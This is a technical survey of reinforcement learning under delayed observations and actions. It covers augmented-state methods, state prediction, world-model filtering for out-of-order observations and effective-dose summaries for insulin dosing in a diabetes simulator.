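Many different augmented states give the agent the same belief about its current state. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) calls these states belief-equivalent. Its example is a one-dimensional navigation task with a one-step delay, in which the position changes by the action plus random noise. An agent last observed at −0.2 that then took the action 0.3 has the same belief about its position as one last observed at 0 that took the action 0.1.

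If the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can merge belief-equivalent augmented states without loss, because each augmented state leads to exactly one present state. Two augmented states that lead to the same present state give the same reward for every action, and after the same action they again share a present state. They can therefore share one value per action. There is at most one merged group per original state, so the 102,400 augmented states reduce to at most 100 groups.

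Merging can fail when the dynamics are random, even if the beliefs over $s_t$ are exactly equal. Suppose the delay is two steps and the state is a coin, which the agent can toss or leave alone at each step. Over the last two steps, one agent tossed the coin and then left it alone, while another left it alone and then tossed it. Both now give heads a probability of one half, but the first agent will see the result of its toss at the next step, and the second only at the step after that. If a correct bet earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each step of waiting reduces the reward by 0.3, the first agent should wait one step, for a reward of 0.7. The second should bet at once, for an expected reward of 0.5, because waiting two steps would earn it only 0.4.

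The general theory of beliefs still holds here, but the POMDP's state is the whole list from $s_{t-\Delta}$ to $s_t$, so a sufficient belief has to cover that list. A belief over $s_t$ alone omits what the agent will learn and when. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* accordingly finds that methods that act only on an estimate of the present state can be suboptimal. Lee and colleagues limit their exact result to deterministic dynamics. For random dynamics, they bound the lost value, and the bound grows with the differences between the merged states' rewards and transitions. The two coin-tossers have different transitions, so equal beliefs alone do not make the bound small.

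### Predicting the present state

The most direct remedy is to calculate the present state and give it to a policy that needs no history. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the Smith predictor of 1957, an industrial controller designed for a delay-free model of the plant. The controller uses that model to predict the plant's present output.

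A learning agent can train a network to predict one step ahead and apply it $\Delta$ times, once for each action since the last seen state. The drawback is that every prediction after the first starts from a predicted state, so errors compound. Suppose the network makes an error of at most $\epsilon$ per step, and one step can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$. The error after $\Delta$ steps is then at most

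$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{\Delta-1}) = \epsilon\, \frac{1 - L^\Delta}{1 - L}$$

If $L$ is 1.1, the bound is about 6 times the one-step error after 5 steps and 57 times after 20.

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) trains a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to forecast the unseen states directly from the augmented state, without feeding its own predictions back in. Its guarantee is better than that of step-by-step prediction whenever the direct forecast's error is smaller than the compounded error above. This depends on how well the transformer has learned, since forecasting 20 steps ahead is harder to learn than forecasting one step.

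A single-state forecast can also mislead an agent when the possible states are far apart. Derman and colleagues describe a random walk with momentum that is equally likely to drift far left or far right. The average forecast is in the middle, where the walker almost never is, so an action suited to the middle would nearly always be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested actors on the four standard tasks with delays of 4, 8 and 12 steps. Actors given a predicted state averaged 84% of the undelayed level, compared with 76% for actors given the augmented state. Prediction did worse when they added strong noise to the actions, scoring 25% against 65% for the augmented state at a delay of four steps. Prediction also failed on Humanoid, whose state has 376 numbers, scoring 18 against 103 for the augmented state at the same delay.

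Zhan and colleagues point to another problem with learning the predictor and the policy separately from recorded data. Small prediction errors lead the policy into situations the data does not cover, where the predictor is even less accurate. They therefore train the two together.

### Training on states that have since arrived

Another group of methods keeps the augmented state for acting but not for all of the learning. The actor has to choose $a_t$ before $s_t$ arrives. The critic has no such deadline, because the agent uses it only in training, and training can wait until the true state is there. Wang and colleagues tested the combinations on the four standard tasks:

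| Actor's input | Critic's input | Average score at delays of 4, 8 and 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last seen state | Last seen state | 1% |
| Augmented state | Augmented state | 39% |
| Last seen state | True state | 51% |
| Augmented state | True state | 76% |

Giving the critic the true state helped even when the actor did not receive its past actions as input. With that critic, giving the actor its past actions added another 25 percentage points.

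Belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), which Kim and colleagues published in 2023, works on the same principle. As *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains, it splits the value of an augmented state into a value on the original state space and a remainder:

$$Q(x_t, a_t) = \sum_{s_t} b(s_t \mid x_t)\, Q_\beta(s_t, a_t) + \zeta$$

The critic learns only $Q_\beta$, whose input in HalfCheetah is 17 numbers and an action, whatever the delay. BPQL ignores the remainder $\zeta$, which exists because the agent's next actions will depend on what it has seen by then, and not only on the true state $s_t$. The actor still has to learn from the full augmented state.

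Variational delayed policy optimization (VDPO) helps the actor too. It first learns a policy for the task without delay, then trains the delayed actor to imitate it. Given $x_t$, the delayed actor should choose the action that the undelayed policy would choose in $s_t$. Lee and colleagues note that imitation suffers if the two policies visit different states. In a random environment, the delayed actor also would not learn to wait for information, such as the result of the coin toss, because the policy it imitates always sees the current state and never has a reason to wait.

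Lee and colleagues' own method, deep delayed homomorphic policy gradient (D2HPG), builds on the merging result. With deterministic dynamics, the merged problem is the original task without delay. The agent can build training examples for that task from its delayed experience by matching each state with the action taken in it and the state that followed. It uses these examples to train an actor and a critic that work without delay. A second actor, which receives the augmented state and chooses the agent's actions, learns to reproduce the mean and spread of the first actor's actions. In the main experiments, the second actor also learns through BPQL, so the results are for the two methods combined.

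### How the methods compare

Lee and colleagues trained each method for one million steps on six MuJoCo tasks, with five random seeds. Naive SAC ignores the delay, augmented SAC applies SAC to the augmented state, and delayed SAC predicts the present step by step. Without a delay, SAC averaged 8,608 on HalfCheetah. With one, the average returns were:

| Method | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
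| Naive SAC | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Delayed SAC | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Augmented SAC | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| VDPO | 4,820 | 3,329 | 2,342 |
| BPQL | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| D2HPG | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

Augmented SAC has all the information it needs at every delay, but it learns almost nothing at a delay of 20 steps. D2HPG and BPQL get about the same return at a delay of 5, but D2HPG gets a much higher return at 20. D2HPG also has the highest return on the other five tasks at a delay of 20. At shorter delays, VDPO beats D2HPG on some tasks, including Ant and Walker2d at a delay of 5.

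These figures are averages over evaluations throughout training, so a method that learns slowly scores low even if its final policy is good. This helps explain why, on the Ant task, VDPO with a delay of 5 averaged 4,373 while SAC without any delay averaged 3,279. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* proves that a delay cannot raise the best achievable return, so VDPO must have learned faster than SAC or found a better policy in the same number of steps.

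Lee and colleagues then made the tasks random by adding noise to the executed actions, with a delay of 10 steps. When the noise's standard deviation was 5% of the largest possible action, D2HPG lost at most 10% of its noise-free return on the five tasks they tested. At 10% noise, it lost between 16% and 35%, and BPQL lost between 11% and 31%. On HalfCheetah, D2HPG lost 35% and BPQL 25%, which would put BPQL ahead, with a return of about 3,200 against 2,960. The comparison does not include SAC with noise but no delay, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the noise itself and how much from being unable to see it in time.

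Direct forecasting did better than D2HPG at very long delays. Lee and colleagues compared final returns on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is SAC without delay. On HalfCheetah, D2HPG scored 0.47 at a delay of 8 steps, 0.42 at 32 and 0.19 at 128, while a direct forecaster scored 0.35, 0.42 and 0.41. They describe D2HPG as competitive at 32 steps, but on Walker2d at that delay it scored 0.21 and the forecaster scored 0.64. They took the forecaster's scores from its original publication and the reference returns from another implementation of SAC, so small differences mean little.

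### Can a policy that changes over time replace past actions?

Derman and colleagues argue that the agent does not need augmented states. They study delayed execution, in which the agent sees the present state but its action takes effect $\Delta$ steps later. They conclude that a Markov policy, which uses only the latest state the agent has seen, can reach the highest return as long as it may be non-stationary, meaning that its rule can change from step to step. If this were right, an agent could track the time step instead of remembering its past actions.

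The theorem says that for any policy that uses the full history, there is a non-stationary Markov policy under which each executed action $a_t$ occurs together with $s_{t-\Delta}$, the latest state the agent had seen when it chose the action, as often as under the original policy. But the reward depends on how often $a_t$ occurs together with $s_t$. The actions still waiting to take effect influence $s_t$, and an agent that remembers them can choose $a_t$ accordingly. The proof leaves out this dependence because it treats $a_t$ as independent of $s_t$.

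A small example with a delay of one step shows the difference. From a fixed start, the environment sends the agent to L or R with equal probability. L leads to X with probability 0.8 and to Y with probability 0.2, while R leads to X with probability 0.2 and to Y with probability 0.8. In X or Y, the agent has to name the state it is in and earns 1 if it is right. Answering "X" takes it to A and answering "Y" takes it to B, where it again earns 1 for naming the state correctly.

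When the agent gives its first answer, it has seen only L or R. It answers "X" after L and "Y" after R, and is right 80% of the time. When it gives its second answer, it has just seen whether the earlier state was X or Y. If it remembers its first answer, it can tell whether it is in A or B, and its expected total is 1.8. If it has only the latest observation and the time, it can guess its first answer with 80% reliability, for an expected total of 1.6, the most that any rule based on those two inputs can achieve. Always answering "X" would make the first answer predictable, but would lower the expected total to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

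In special cases, a clock is enough, and the agent doesn't need to remember its actions. In the two-state environment above, the agent's actions don't affect the state. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state, it can follow a fixed plan, and the time alone determines which actions it has taken.

Delayed-Q, the algorithm that Derman and colleagues propose, uses past actions. It feeds the latest observed state and the queue of pending actions through a forward model, one action at a time, and then chooses the best action for the predicted state. They call this a non-stationary Markov policy because the queue changes over time, but the queue is the same part of the history that the augmented state adds.

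Delayed-Q's value function covers only the original states, so it does not grow with the delay. In the maze, the number of training episodes it needed grew linearly with the delay instead of exponentially. It did best in 39 of 42 experiments, which covered mazes, two balancing and swinging tasks and eight Atari games, with delays of up to 25 steps. In the Atari games, however, the forward model was the game simulator, which an agent would not normally have. For a noisy pole-balancing task with a learned model, Derman and colleagues estimate that a better model could raise the reward by 20–30% at long delays.

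They also tried a recurrent policy on Atari, and it did no better than an agent that ignored the delay. They attributed this to their theorem, arguing that earlier states cannot help. Training difficulty is a more likely explanation. Wang and colleagues gave a recurrent actor the latest state and the last action at every step, so everything it needed passed through its memory. With a delay of four steps, it scored 38%, while an actor that received the same four actions in a plain list scored 78%.

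## Robots whose observations arrive late and out of order

The simulated robots in the last section always received their observations after the same number of steps. Over a network, the delay changes from one message to the next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020), Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues measured the delays between a computer and a flying robot connected by WiFi. A few messages took as long as a second, or 50 of the 20-millisecond steps they used in their experiments. A slow message can arrive after ones the robot sent later, so the agent receives observations out of order.

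*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in POMDPs. The observation $o_\tau$ arrives at step $\tau + d_\tau$, where $d_\tau$ is a random delay between 0 and a maximum $D$. At any step, the agent may receive zero, one or several observations. The agent knows each observation's age from its timestamp, but it doesn't know when the missing ones will arrive.

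Disorder is normal with such delays. If all delays from 0 to 10 steps are equally likely, 65% of observations arrive at the same time as a newer one or after it. If delays range from 0 to 20 steps, again with equal likelihood, 74% do. The newest available observation is still fairly recent, on average 2.9 steps old in the first case and 4.4 in the second.

### When the agent can ignore late observations

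Suppose each observation is the full state, and $s_8$ arrives before $s_7$. By the Markov property, $s_7$ adds nothing to what the agent can predict from $s_8$ and its actions since then, so the agent can ignore $s_7$. In *Revisiting State Augmentation methods for Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Delays*, Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021) therefore give their agent an augmented state, which consists of the newest state received and the actions taken since then. It gets one action longer at each step in which no newer state arrives, and they pad it with blanks to keep the network's input a fixed size. With delays between 0 and 10 steps, the agent learned near-optimal policies on three small control tasks.

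The agent still needs the rewards from the steps it skips. Ramstedt and colleagues suggest that the robot send a running total of its rewards with each observation. The difference between two totals is then the sum of the rewards received between those observations.

Their algorithm, Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC), is a version of SAC that also ignores late states. Its input is the newest state, a fixed number of past actions and the measured delays. DCAC uses the delays to decide how to reuse old data. If an action takes five steps to affect what the agent sees, the next few observations and rewards in a stored record would have been the same whatever the agent had chosen. DCAC can therefore replace the recorded actions with those its current policy would choose, and treat this stretch of the record as if the current policy had produced it. The critic then adds up several recorded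 rewards and estimates only the rest, so errors in its estimate matter less. *Learning from Delay Distributions* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the distribution of the delays to reconstruct the returns, and its method did significantly better than earlier delay-aware methods on MuJoCo tasks.

### When late observations matter

A robot that observes only the angles of its joints needs at least two observations to estimate their speeds. Suppose a joint was at 3 degrees at step 7 and at 5 degrees at step 8, and the reading from step 8 arrives first. When the reading from step 7 arrives, the agent can calculate that the joint is moving at 2 degrees per step, unless it ignores that reading as out of date.

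Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*, tested agents on HalfCheetah with a fixed delay of five steps and removed more and more of the velocities from the observations. DCAC's return fell sharply. An agent with a world model did much better because it could infer the missing velocities from earlier observations. The fixed delay made this easier because the observations arrived in order, so the world model could process them one by one, five steps late.

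With random delays, the agent could update its belief with whatever has arrived and correct it when a missing observation turns up. Karamzade and colleagues use the parity of a series of bits to show why this can fail. Suppose the environment produces a random bit at each step, and the agent needs to know whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The first five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, but the third is late. The agent has seen two 1s, so the total is even if the missing bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. Its belief is therefore one half for even and one half for odd.

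The third bit arrives, and it is a 1. An agent that has kept the other four bits counts three 1s in all and knows that the total is odd. If it has kept only its belief, it can swap the probabilities of odd and even, but this changes nothing because both are one half.

No update rule that uses only the current belief and the late bit can always be right. If the second bit had been 1 instead of 0, the belief before the late bit arrived would still have been one half and the late bit would have been the same, but the correct answer afterwards would have been "even".

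The belief is still a sufficient statistic if it covers the POMDP's whole state, including the observations still in transit. Such a belief would record that the total is odd if the missing bit is 1 and even if it is 0, and the late bit would then show which is true. But the belief has to cover every combination of missing observations. Ten missing bits have 1,024 combinations, and camera images have far too many to track. Keeping the raw observations that have arrived is much more practical. For parity, a count of the 1s received would be enough because the order of the bits doesn't matter, but a robot's observations have to be combined in the right order, with the right actions in between.

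### A filter that goes back to the last complete point

The agent doesn't have to keep its observations forever. Let $\kappa$ be the step of the oldest missing observation. Every earlier observation has arrived, so the agent will never have to revise its estimate for step $\kappa - 1$. It stores that estimate as a checkpoint and deletes the observations that went into it.

The maximum delay $D$ limits how many observations the buffer can hold. The observation $o_\kappa$ must arrive by step $\kappa + D$ and has not arrived by the present step $t$, so $t - \kappa < D$. The buffer can contain only observations from the $t - \kappa$ steps after $\kappa$, so it holds fewer than $D$ of them. The agent also keeps the actions it has taken since the checkpoint.

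Karamzade and colleagues combine this buffer with Dreamer, a method that learns a world model and trains its policy on trajectories that the model generates. The world model describes the situation at step $\tau$ by a latent state $x_\tau$, and has two learned rules for updating it. The posterior $q$ uses the new observation, while the prediction $p$ does without one. Their agent, DA-Dreamer (for "delay-aware"), starts at the checkpoint and works forward to the present:

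$$x_\tau \sim \begin{cases} p(\,\cdot \mid a_{\tau-1}, x_{\tau-1}) & \text{while } o_\tau \text{ is missing} \\ q(\,\cdot \mid o_\tau, a_{\tau-1}, x_{\tau-1}) & \text{once } o_\tau \text{ has arrived} \end{cases}$$

This works like a Bayes filter that skips the reweighting step when an observation is missing. Suppose the maximum delay is four steps, and at step 10 the observations from steps 7, 9 and 10 are missing. The agent returns to its estimate for step 6, predicts step 7, uses $o_8$ for step 8, predicts steps 9 and 10, and acts on the result. At step 11, $o_7$ and $o_{10}$ arrive. The agent returns to step 6 again, but now it has observations for steps 7, 8 and 10 and predicts only steps 9 and 11. It can then move the checkpoint to step 8 and delete $o_7$ and $o_8$.

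The filter is approximate even with a perfect world model, because an exact filter would also use $o_8$ to judge which latent states were likely at step 7. The agent also represents its belief by a single sample in most of the experiments. More samples brought only small gains. Karamzade and colleagues suggest that this is because part of Dreamer's latent state is deterministic, so that part can retain information without sampling.

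Delays don't make the world model harder to train. After each episode, the learner waits for the last observations to arrive, then trains the model on the complete record in the right order. It also stores the delays, so that it can reconstruct what the agent knew at each step and train the policy from there. But the policy practices inside the world model, where no further observations arrive, so it can't learn when waiting for an observation that is on its way would help.

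### Tests with full states and with camera images

The simplest alternative is to give the world model the last $D$ observations and actions, with zeros for any that are missing. Karamzade and colleagues call this agent Stack-Dreamer. They compared both agents with DCAC and with the best method from Wang and colleagues, which they call Encoding. Encoding compresses the newest state and the actions since then into a set of features, and a second network learns to reconstruct the present state from them. The actor receives the features, not the reconstruction.

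The average returns on four of the six MuJoCo tasks, after a million training steps, were:

| Task | Delays | DCAC | Encoding | Stack-Dreamer | DA-Dreamer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0–10 | 3,841 | 4,189 | 1,960 | 4,985 |
| HalfCheetah | 0–20 | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| Hopper | 0–10 | 2,395 | 2,374 | 2,694 | 2,251 |
| Hopper | 0–20 | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
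| Humanoid | 0–10 | 1,063 | 552 | 522 | 1,854 |
| Humanoid | 0–20 | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |
| Swimmer | 0–10 | 41 | 122 | 347 | 347 |
| Swimmer | 0–20 | 34 | 118 | 348 | 350 |

DA-Dreamer also did best on HumanoidStandup, and all four methods were close together on Reacher.

These observations are full states, so DCAC and Encoding lose nothing by ignoring late ones. The table therefore doesn't show how much using late observations helps. Some of the differences also have little to do with delays, because DCAC and Encoding build on algorithms other than Dreamer. For example, in the 2024 experiments with a fixed delay of just two steps, DCAC scored 42 on Swimmer, while four versions of Dreamer scored between 229 and 306.

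Stack-Dreamer is the fairer comparison, since it differs from DA-Dreamer mainly in how it handles delays. DA-Dreamer was far ahead on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly lost on Hopper with delays up to 20 steps. Karamzade and colleagues argue that stacking works in simple settings and fails when observations are large. That fits the results on Humanoid and Hopper, where twenty observations contain 7,520 and 220 numbers respectively. But a HalfCheetah observation has 17 numbers, not many more than Hopper's 11, so size can't be the whole explanation.

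Encoding had the highest return on HalfCheetah with the longer delays. Its return hardly changed when the maximum delay doubled, while DA-Dreamer's fell by 41%. With delays up to 10 steps and random noise added to the actions, Encoding was slightly ahead of DA-Dreamer at the three lower noise levels, and DA-Dreamer was ahead at the two highest.

The camera tests used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. A single image doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so the agent has to combine several. DA-Dreamer's rivals here were a memoryless agent, which treats the latest image as the current one, and an agent that does nothing until a new image arrives. Waiting worked reliably only on the easiest task with short delays. With delays close to 20 steps in episodes of 50 steps, the success rates of the other two were:

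| Task | Memoryless | DA-Dreamer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press a button behind a wall | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| Slide a plate | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reach a target | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Close a drawer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With delays of 0 to 5 steps, the memoryless agent did slightly better on the button task, with 0.99 against 0.90.

The large gains in the table are mostly evidence that handling long delays helps. The delays had a standard deviation of one step, so just 15% of neighbouring images changed places. An agent that predicted the present from an in-order sequence of images might have done nearly as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

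### New delay patterns and prediction errors

Networks change, so an agent may face delays it didn't train with. Karamzade and colleagues trained all four methods with delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested them with other ranges. With delays of 0 to 10, DA-Dreamer did much better than before, and with delays of 10 to 20 it did only slightly worse. Encoding showed the same pattern more weakly. Stack-Dreamer and DCAC barely benefited from shorter delays, and Stack-Dreamer got much worse with longer ones. DCAC's fixed list of actions also rules out delays longer than those in training.

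The filter can also be added to an agent trained without delays. On HalfCheetah with delays of 0 to 10 steps, this agent scored 2,642, about half the score of the agent trained with delays. On Humanoid it did almost as well, with 1,809 against 1,854, and on HumanoidStandup it did better.

Going back to the checkpoint takes time because DA-Dreamer may need as many latent-state updates per step as the maximum delay, while an ordinary Dreamer agent needs only one. Prediction errors can also accumulate over a run of missing observations, as they do with a fixed delay. In the 2024 experiments on HalfCheetah, increasing the fixed delay from two steps to 20 reduced the score of an agent that predicted the present latent state step by step from 2,570 to 600. The score of an agent whose policy received the last known latent state and the actions since then fell from 5,130 to 1,930. Errors accumulate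 less with random delays than with a fixed delay equal to their maximum, because each observation that arrives corrects the estimate.

Karamzade and colleagues suggest replacing the step-by-step filter with a transformer. The transformer in *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* would need changes because its input is the augmented state, which has no place for scattered observations. It also uses rewards from steps whose states have not arrived, and an agent with late rewards wouldn't have those rewards.

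### Treating every delay as the longest one

An agent can avoid using observations out of order by waiting. The conservative agent in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* uses each state only when it is exactly as old as the maximum delay. By then every earlier state has arrived too, so the problem has a fixed delay and any method for fixed delays will work. Waiting would also solve the parity problem for old bits, because an ordinary filter could then process them in order.

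The conservative agent acts on a state as old as the maximum delay and ignores anything newer. The paper's tests drew each delay uniformly from 1 step up to a maximum of 5, 10 or 20 steps. With a maximum of 20, the newest available state is 5.3 steps old on average, but the agent uses one that is 20 steps old.

The published results suggest that this trade-off is worthwhile. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is SAC without delay, the conservative agent with BPQL averaged 0.91, 0.81 and 0.48 over six MuJoCo tasks at the three maximum delays. The best of the other methods averaged 0.63, 0.47 and 0.37.

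However, the paper assumes that agents must use states in order, without skipping any, one per step. Once one state arrives 20 steps late, all later states have to wait for it, so the agent uses them at least 20 steps late too. Nath and colleagues criticise an earlier model with in-order observations because its delay can only grow. Under such a rule, the conservative agent loses very little, since every other agent soon faces the maximum delay too.

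Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, study a setting where actions also travel over the network, so the agent doesn't know when they will arrive. The agent sends a table of actions with one row for each possible delay, and a buffer on the robot picks the row that matches the actual delay. To fill in the row for a delay of $k$ steps, the agent assumes that its previous messages also took $k$ steps. It can then work out which actions the robot will carry out in the meantime, and a learned model predicts their effect.

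Wikman and colleagues tested this agent, ACDA, on MuJoCo tasks with slightly noisy actions and WiFi delays recorded in a university library. On HalfCheetah it scored 8,369, while VDPO and BPQL, which treated every delay as the longest one, scored 4,159 and 3,209. On Humanoid, ACDA scored 5,606 and the other two about 1,000. Some of this gap comes from assuming the longest delay. When they also let the fixed-delay methods assume shorter delays, which the real ones sometimes exceeded, ACDA came first in only 15 of 25 combinations of task and delay pattern. ACDA also needs observations to arrive in order, so it doesn't solve the problem that DA-Dreamer addresses.

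Rare, very long delays are the worst case for the conservative agent. With the flying robot's WiFi connection, it would always have to act on states a second old. Ramstedt and colleagues found that a newer message almost always overtook any message that took longer than 80 milliseconds, or four steps, and that they could cap the delays without any visible loss. The conservative agent paper likewise suggests a cutoff that only a few observations exceed, after which the agent reuses the last state. This does little harm if each observation is the full state. In the parity problem, losing a single bit to the cutoff would force the agent to guess for the rest of the episode.

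## Insulin dosing while earlier doses are still acting

People with type 1 diabetes can't produce the insulin their bodies need to keep blood glucose down. Too little insulin causes long-term damage, and too much causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to coma or death. A closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a control program uses the readings to set the dose that a pump delivers. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

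This loop has three lags. Insulin pumped under the skin takes time to reach the bloodstream, and it then keeps lowering glucose for hours. The sensor also lags because it measures glucose in the interstitial fluid between cells, where glucose follows blood glucose only gradually.

The monitor's lag is short. Glucose takes about 5 to 10 minutes to pass from the blood to the fluid, and the device's data processing can add to this, according to *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system* (2010). A 2024 medical review, *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring*, gives a total of 8 to 10 minutes but cites reports of up to 45.

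Insulin acts much more slowly. In *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023) assume that the effects of meals and large doses last up to about eight hours, while other modellers assume four. These are engineers' working figures, and the true times vary between people.

### Past doses and past glucose levels

Each insulin dose acts over time, so the current effect depends on past doses. The agent has a record of those doses and only has to add up what remains of each. The monitor's readings are smoothed over past blood glucose levels, which the agent can't observe directly, so it has to estimate them from the readings, as with the tank's thermometer.

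The simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the thermometer's rule for the monitor. Suppose the fluid lags by 10 minutes and blood glucose has been falling steadily by 2 mg/dL per minute. The monitor then reads 20 mg/dL too high, showing 85 when the blood is already at 65, which is hypoglycemia. Five minutes earlier it showed 95, so the agent can correct the latest reading by adding twice the last change: $85 + 2 \times (-10) = 65$. *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* notes that the lag is minimal when blood glucose isn't changing rapidly.

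The agent needs both an earlier glucose reading and a list of past doses. The list can't replace the earlier reading, because a meal or exercise may also have changed glucose. Two readings show how fast glucose is falling now, but not how much insulin from past doses has yet to act.

### The effective dose

Basu, Legault and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing*, define a class of problems for drugs that act over many steps. They call it the prolonged action effect POMDP, or PAE-POMDP. In such a problem, an action affects the state for the next $\kappa$ steps, so the next state depends on the present one and on a whole list of actions:

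$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, a_{t-1}, \dots, a_{t-\kappa})$$

An agent could keep the whole list of doses, as in the augmented state, but six possible doses at each of 15 steps already give about 470 billion lists.

Basu and colleagues replace the list with a single number, using three assumptions from pharmacology. A drug's effect depends on its concentration, the concentration falls by a fixed factor $\lambda$ at each step, and the effects of separate doses add up. The total still acting at step $t$ is then

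$$e_t = a_{t-1} + \lambda a_{t-2} + \lambda^2 a_{t-3} + \dots$$

Every term after the first contains a factor of $\lambda$, and what remains after taking it out is exactly $e_{t-1}$. The agent can therefore update the total without storing any old doses:

$$e_t = \lambda e_{t-1} + a_{t-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

The effective action $e_t$ is an effective dose when the action is giving a drug. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a dose of 5 units followed by none gives effective doses of 5, 4 and 3.2 units at the next three steps.

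The agent needs this number because patients with the same glucose reading can need different doses. Suppose each effective unit lowers glucose by 2 mg/dL per step and nothing else affects it. Patients A and B both have a reading of 160 mg/dL. Patient A took 5 units at the previous step, and patient B has taken none. Patient A's dose will lower glucose by $2 \times (5 + 4 + 3.2 + \dots) = 50$, to a healthy 110. Another 5 units would bring it down to 60. Patient B will stay at 160 without insulin and needs the 5 units that would harm patient A. A memoryless policy has to treat the two patients alike because their current readings are the same.

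### Why one number needs exponential decay

Suppose a dose has some other pattern of effects over time, with weight $w_k$ after $k$ steps. The total effect now is $E_t = w_1 a_{t-1} + w_2 a_{t-2} + \dots$. A dose of 1 unit taken $k$ steps ago contributes $w_k$, and so does a dose of $w_k / w_1$ taken one step ago. At the next step, the older dose contributes $w_{k+1}$ and the newer one $w_k w_2 / w_1$. These are equal only if

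$$\frac{w_{k+1}}{w_k} = \frac{w_2}{w_1}$$

For $E_t$ to be enough on its own, this must hold for every $k$. The weights must therefore decay exponentially, shrinking by the same factor at each step.

Many controllers instead track "insulin on board", the amount of insulin that has yet to act. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts 25% per hour and assumes that insulin is active for four hours. If this means a quarter of the original dose each hour, a patient who took 2 units two hours ago has 1 unit on board, and so does one who has just taken 1 unit. An hour later, the first has 0.5 units and the second has 0.75. Under this rule, insulin on board isn't a complete summary of past doses, because two patients with the same amount now can have different amounts later.

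Real insulin also has to be absorbed, so its effect rises before it falls. The simplest model of a delayed peak has two stages, with an amount $d_t$ under the skin and an active amount $c_t$:

$$d_t = 0.8\, d_{t-1} + a_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = 0.8\, c_{t-1} + 0.2\, d_{t-1}$$

After a dose of 5 units, the active amount peaks at about 2.05 in the fifth and sixth steps. The amount is similar after three steps (1.6) and after nine (1.68), but it next rises to 1.92 in the first case and falls to 1.51 in the second. The agent needs both $c_t$ and $d_t$ to tell these cases apart. If a dose also did nothing for its first few steps, the agent, like the robots whose motors respond late, would have to remember each dose separately until it began to act.

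Some designers add rough clues instead. The agent in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* receives insulin on board and the time since the last large dose, which helps show whether the insulin's effect is still building up.

### What Effective-DQN achieved

Basu and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy task called MoveBlock, where an agent pushes a block across a slippery floor and sees only its position. Q-learning with the effective action consistently beat ordinary Q-learning. The effective action substitutes for the hidden velocity, which the agent could also have estimated from two successive positions.

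The main test used Simglucose, an open-source version of a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. At each step, the agent chose a dose from 0 to 5 units. It earned 10 points for each step with glucose between 100 and 150 mg/dL, with a small penalty for large doses. The episode ended with a penalty of 100 if glucose fell below 70 or rose above 200.

The comparison had four policies. A fixed rule gave more insulin at higher readings. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, received only the latest reading. Effective-DQN also received the effective dose. An action-specific deep recurrent Q-network (ADRQN) used recurrent memory to process a 15-step history that included past doses.

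DQN did only slightly better than the fixed rule. Effective-DQN matched ADRQN's return and trained faster, taking 129 minutes per 10,000 episodes compared with ADRQN's 360 minutes. It also used slightly less memory, 1,513 mebibytes compared with 1,623. Basu and colleagues caution that some of the difference in speed may come from how the methods were implemented.

They also ran one trained agent of each kind on ten test episodes. These ended as follows:

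| Agent | Ended below 70 mg/dL | Ended above 200 mg/dL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 10 | 0 |
| ADRQN | 4 | 6 |
| Effective-DQN | 0 | 10 |

DQN gave 1 unit at every step until glucose was too low. Effective-DQN also never gave more than 1 unit at a time, but it stopped when enough insulin was still active. Basu and colleagues stress that it never ended in hypoglycemia, which is the more immediate danger. However, every episode ended with glucose too high. The choice of doses may be part of the reason, because they suspect that giving 2 units at once, or 1 unit more often, might have pushed glucose too low.

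The match with ADRQN is also weaker evidence than it looks. Effective-DQN used $\lambda = 0.99$, so a dose took 69 steps to lose half its effect, and the last 15 doses account for only 14% of the total weight in $e_t$. If that decay is realistic, ADRQN may have lacked much of the relevant history. A recurrent agent with a longer record might have done better, though it would have been slower to train.

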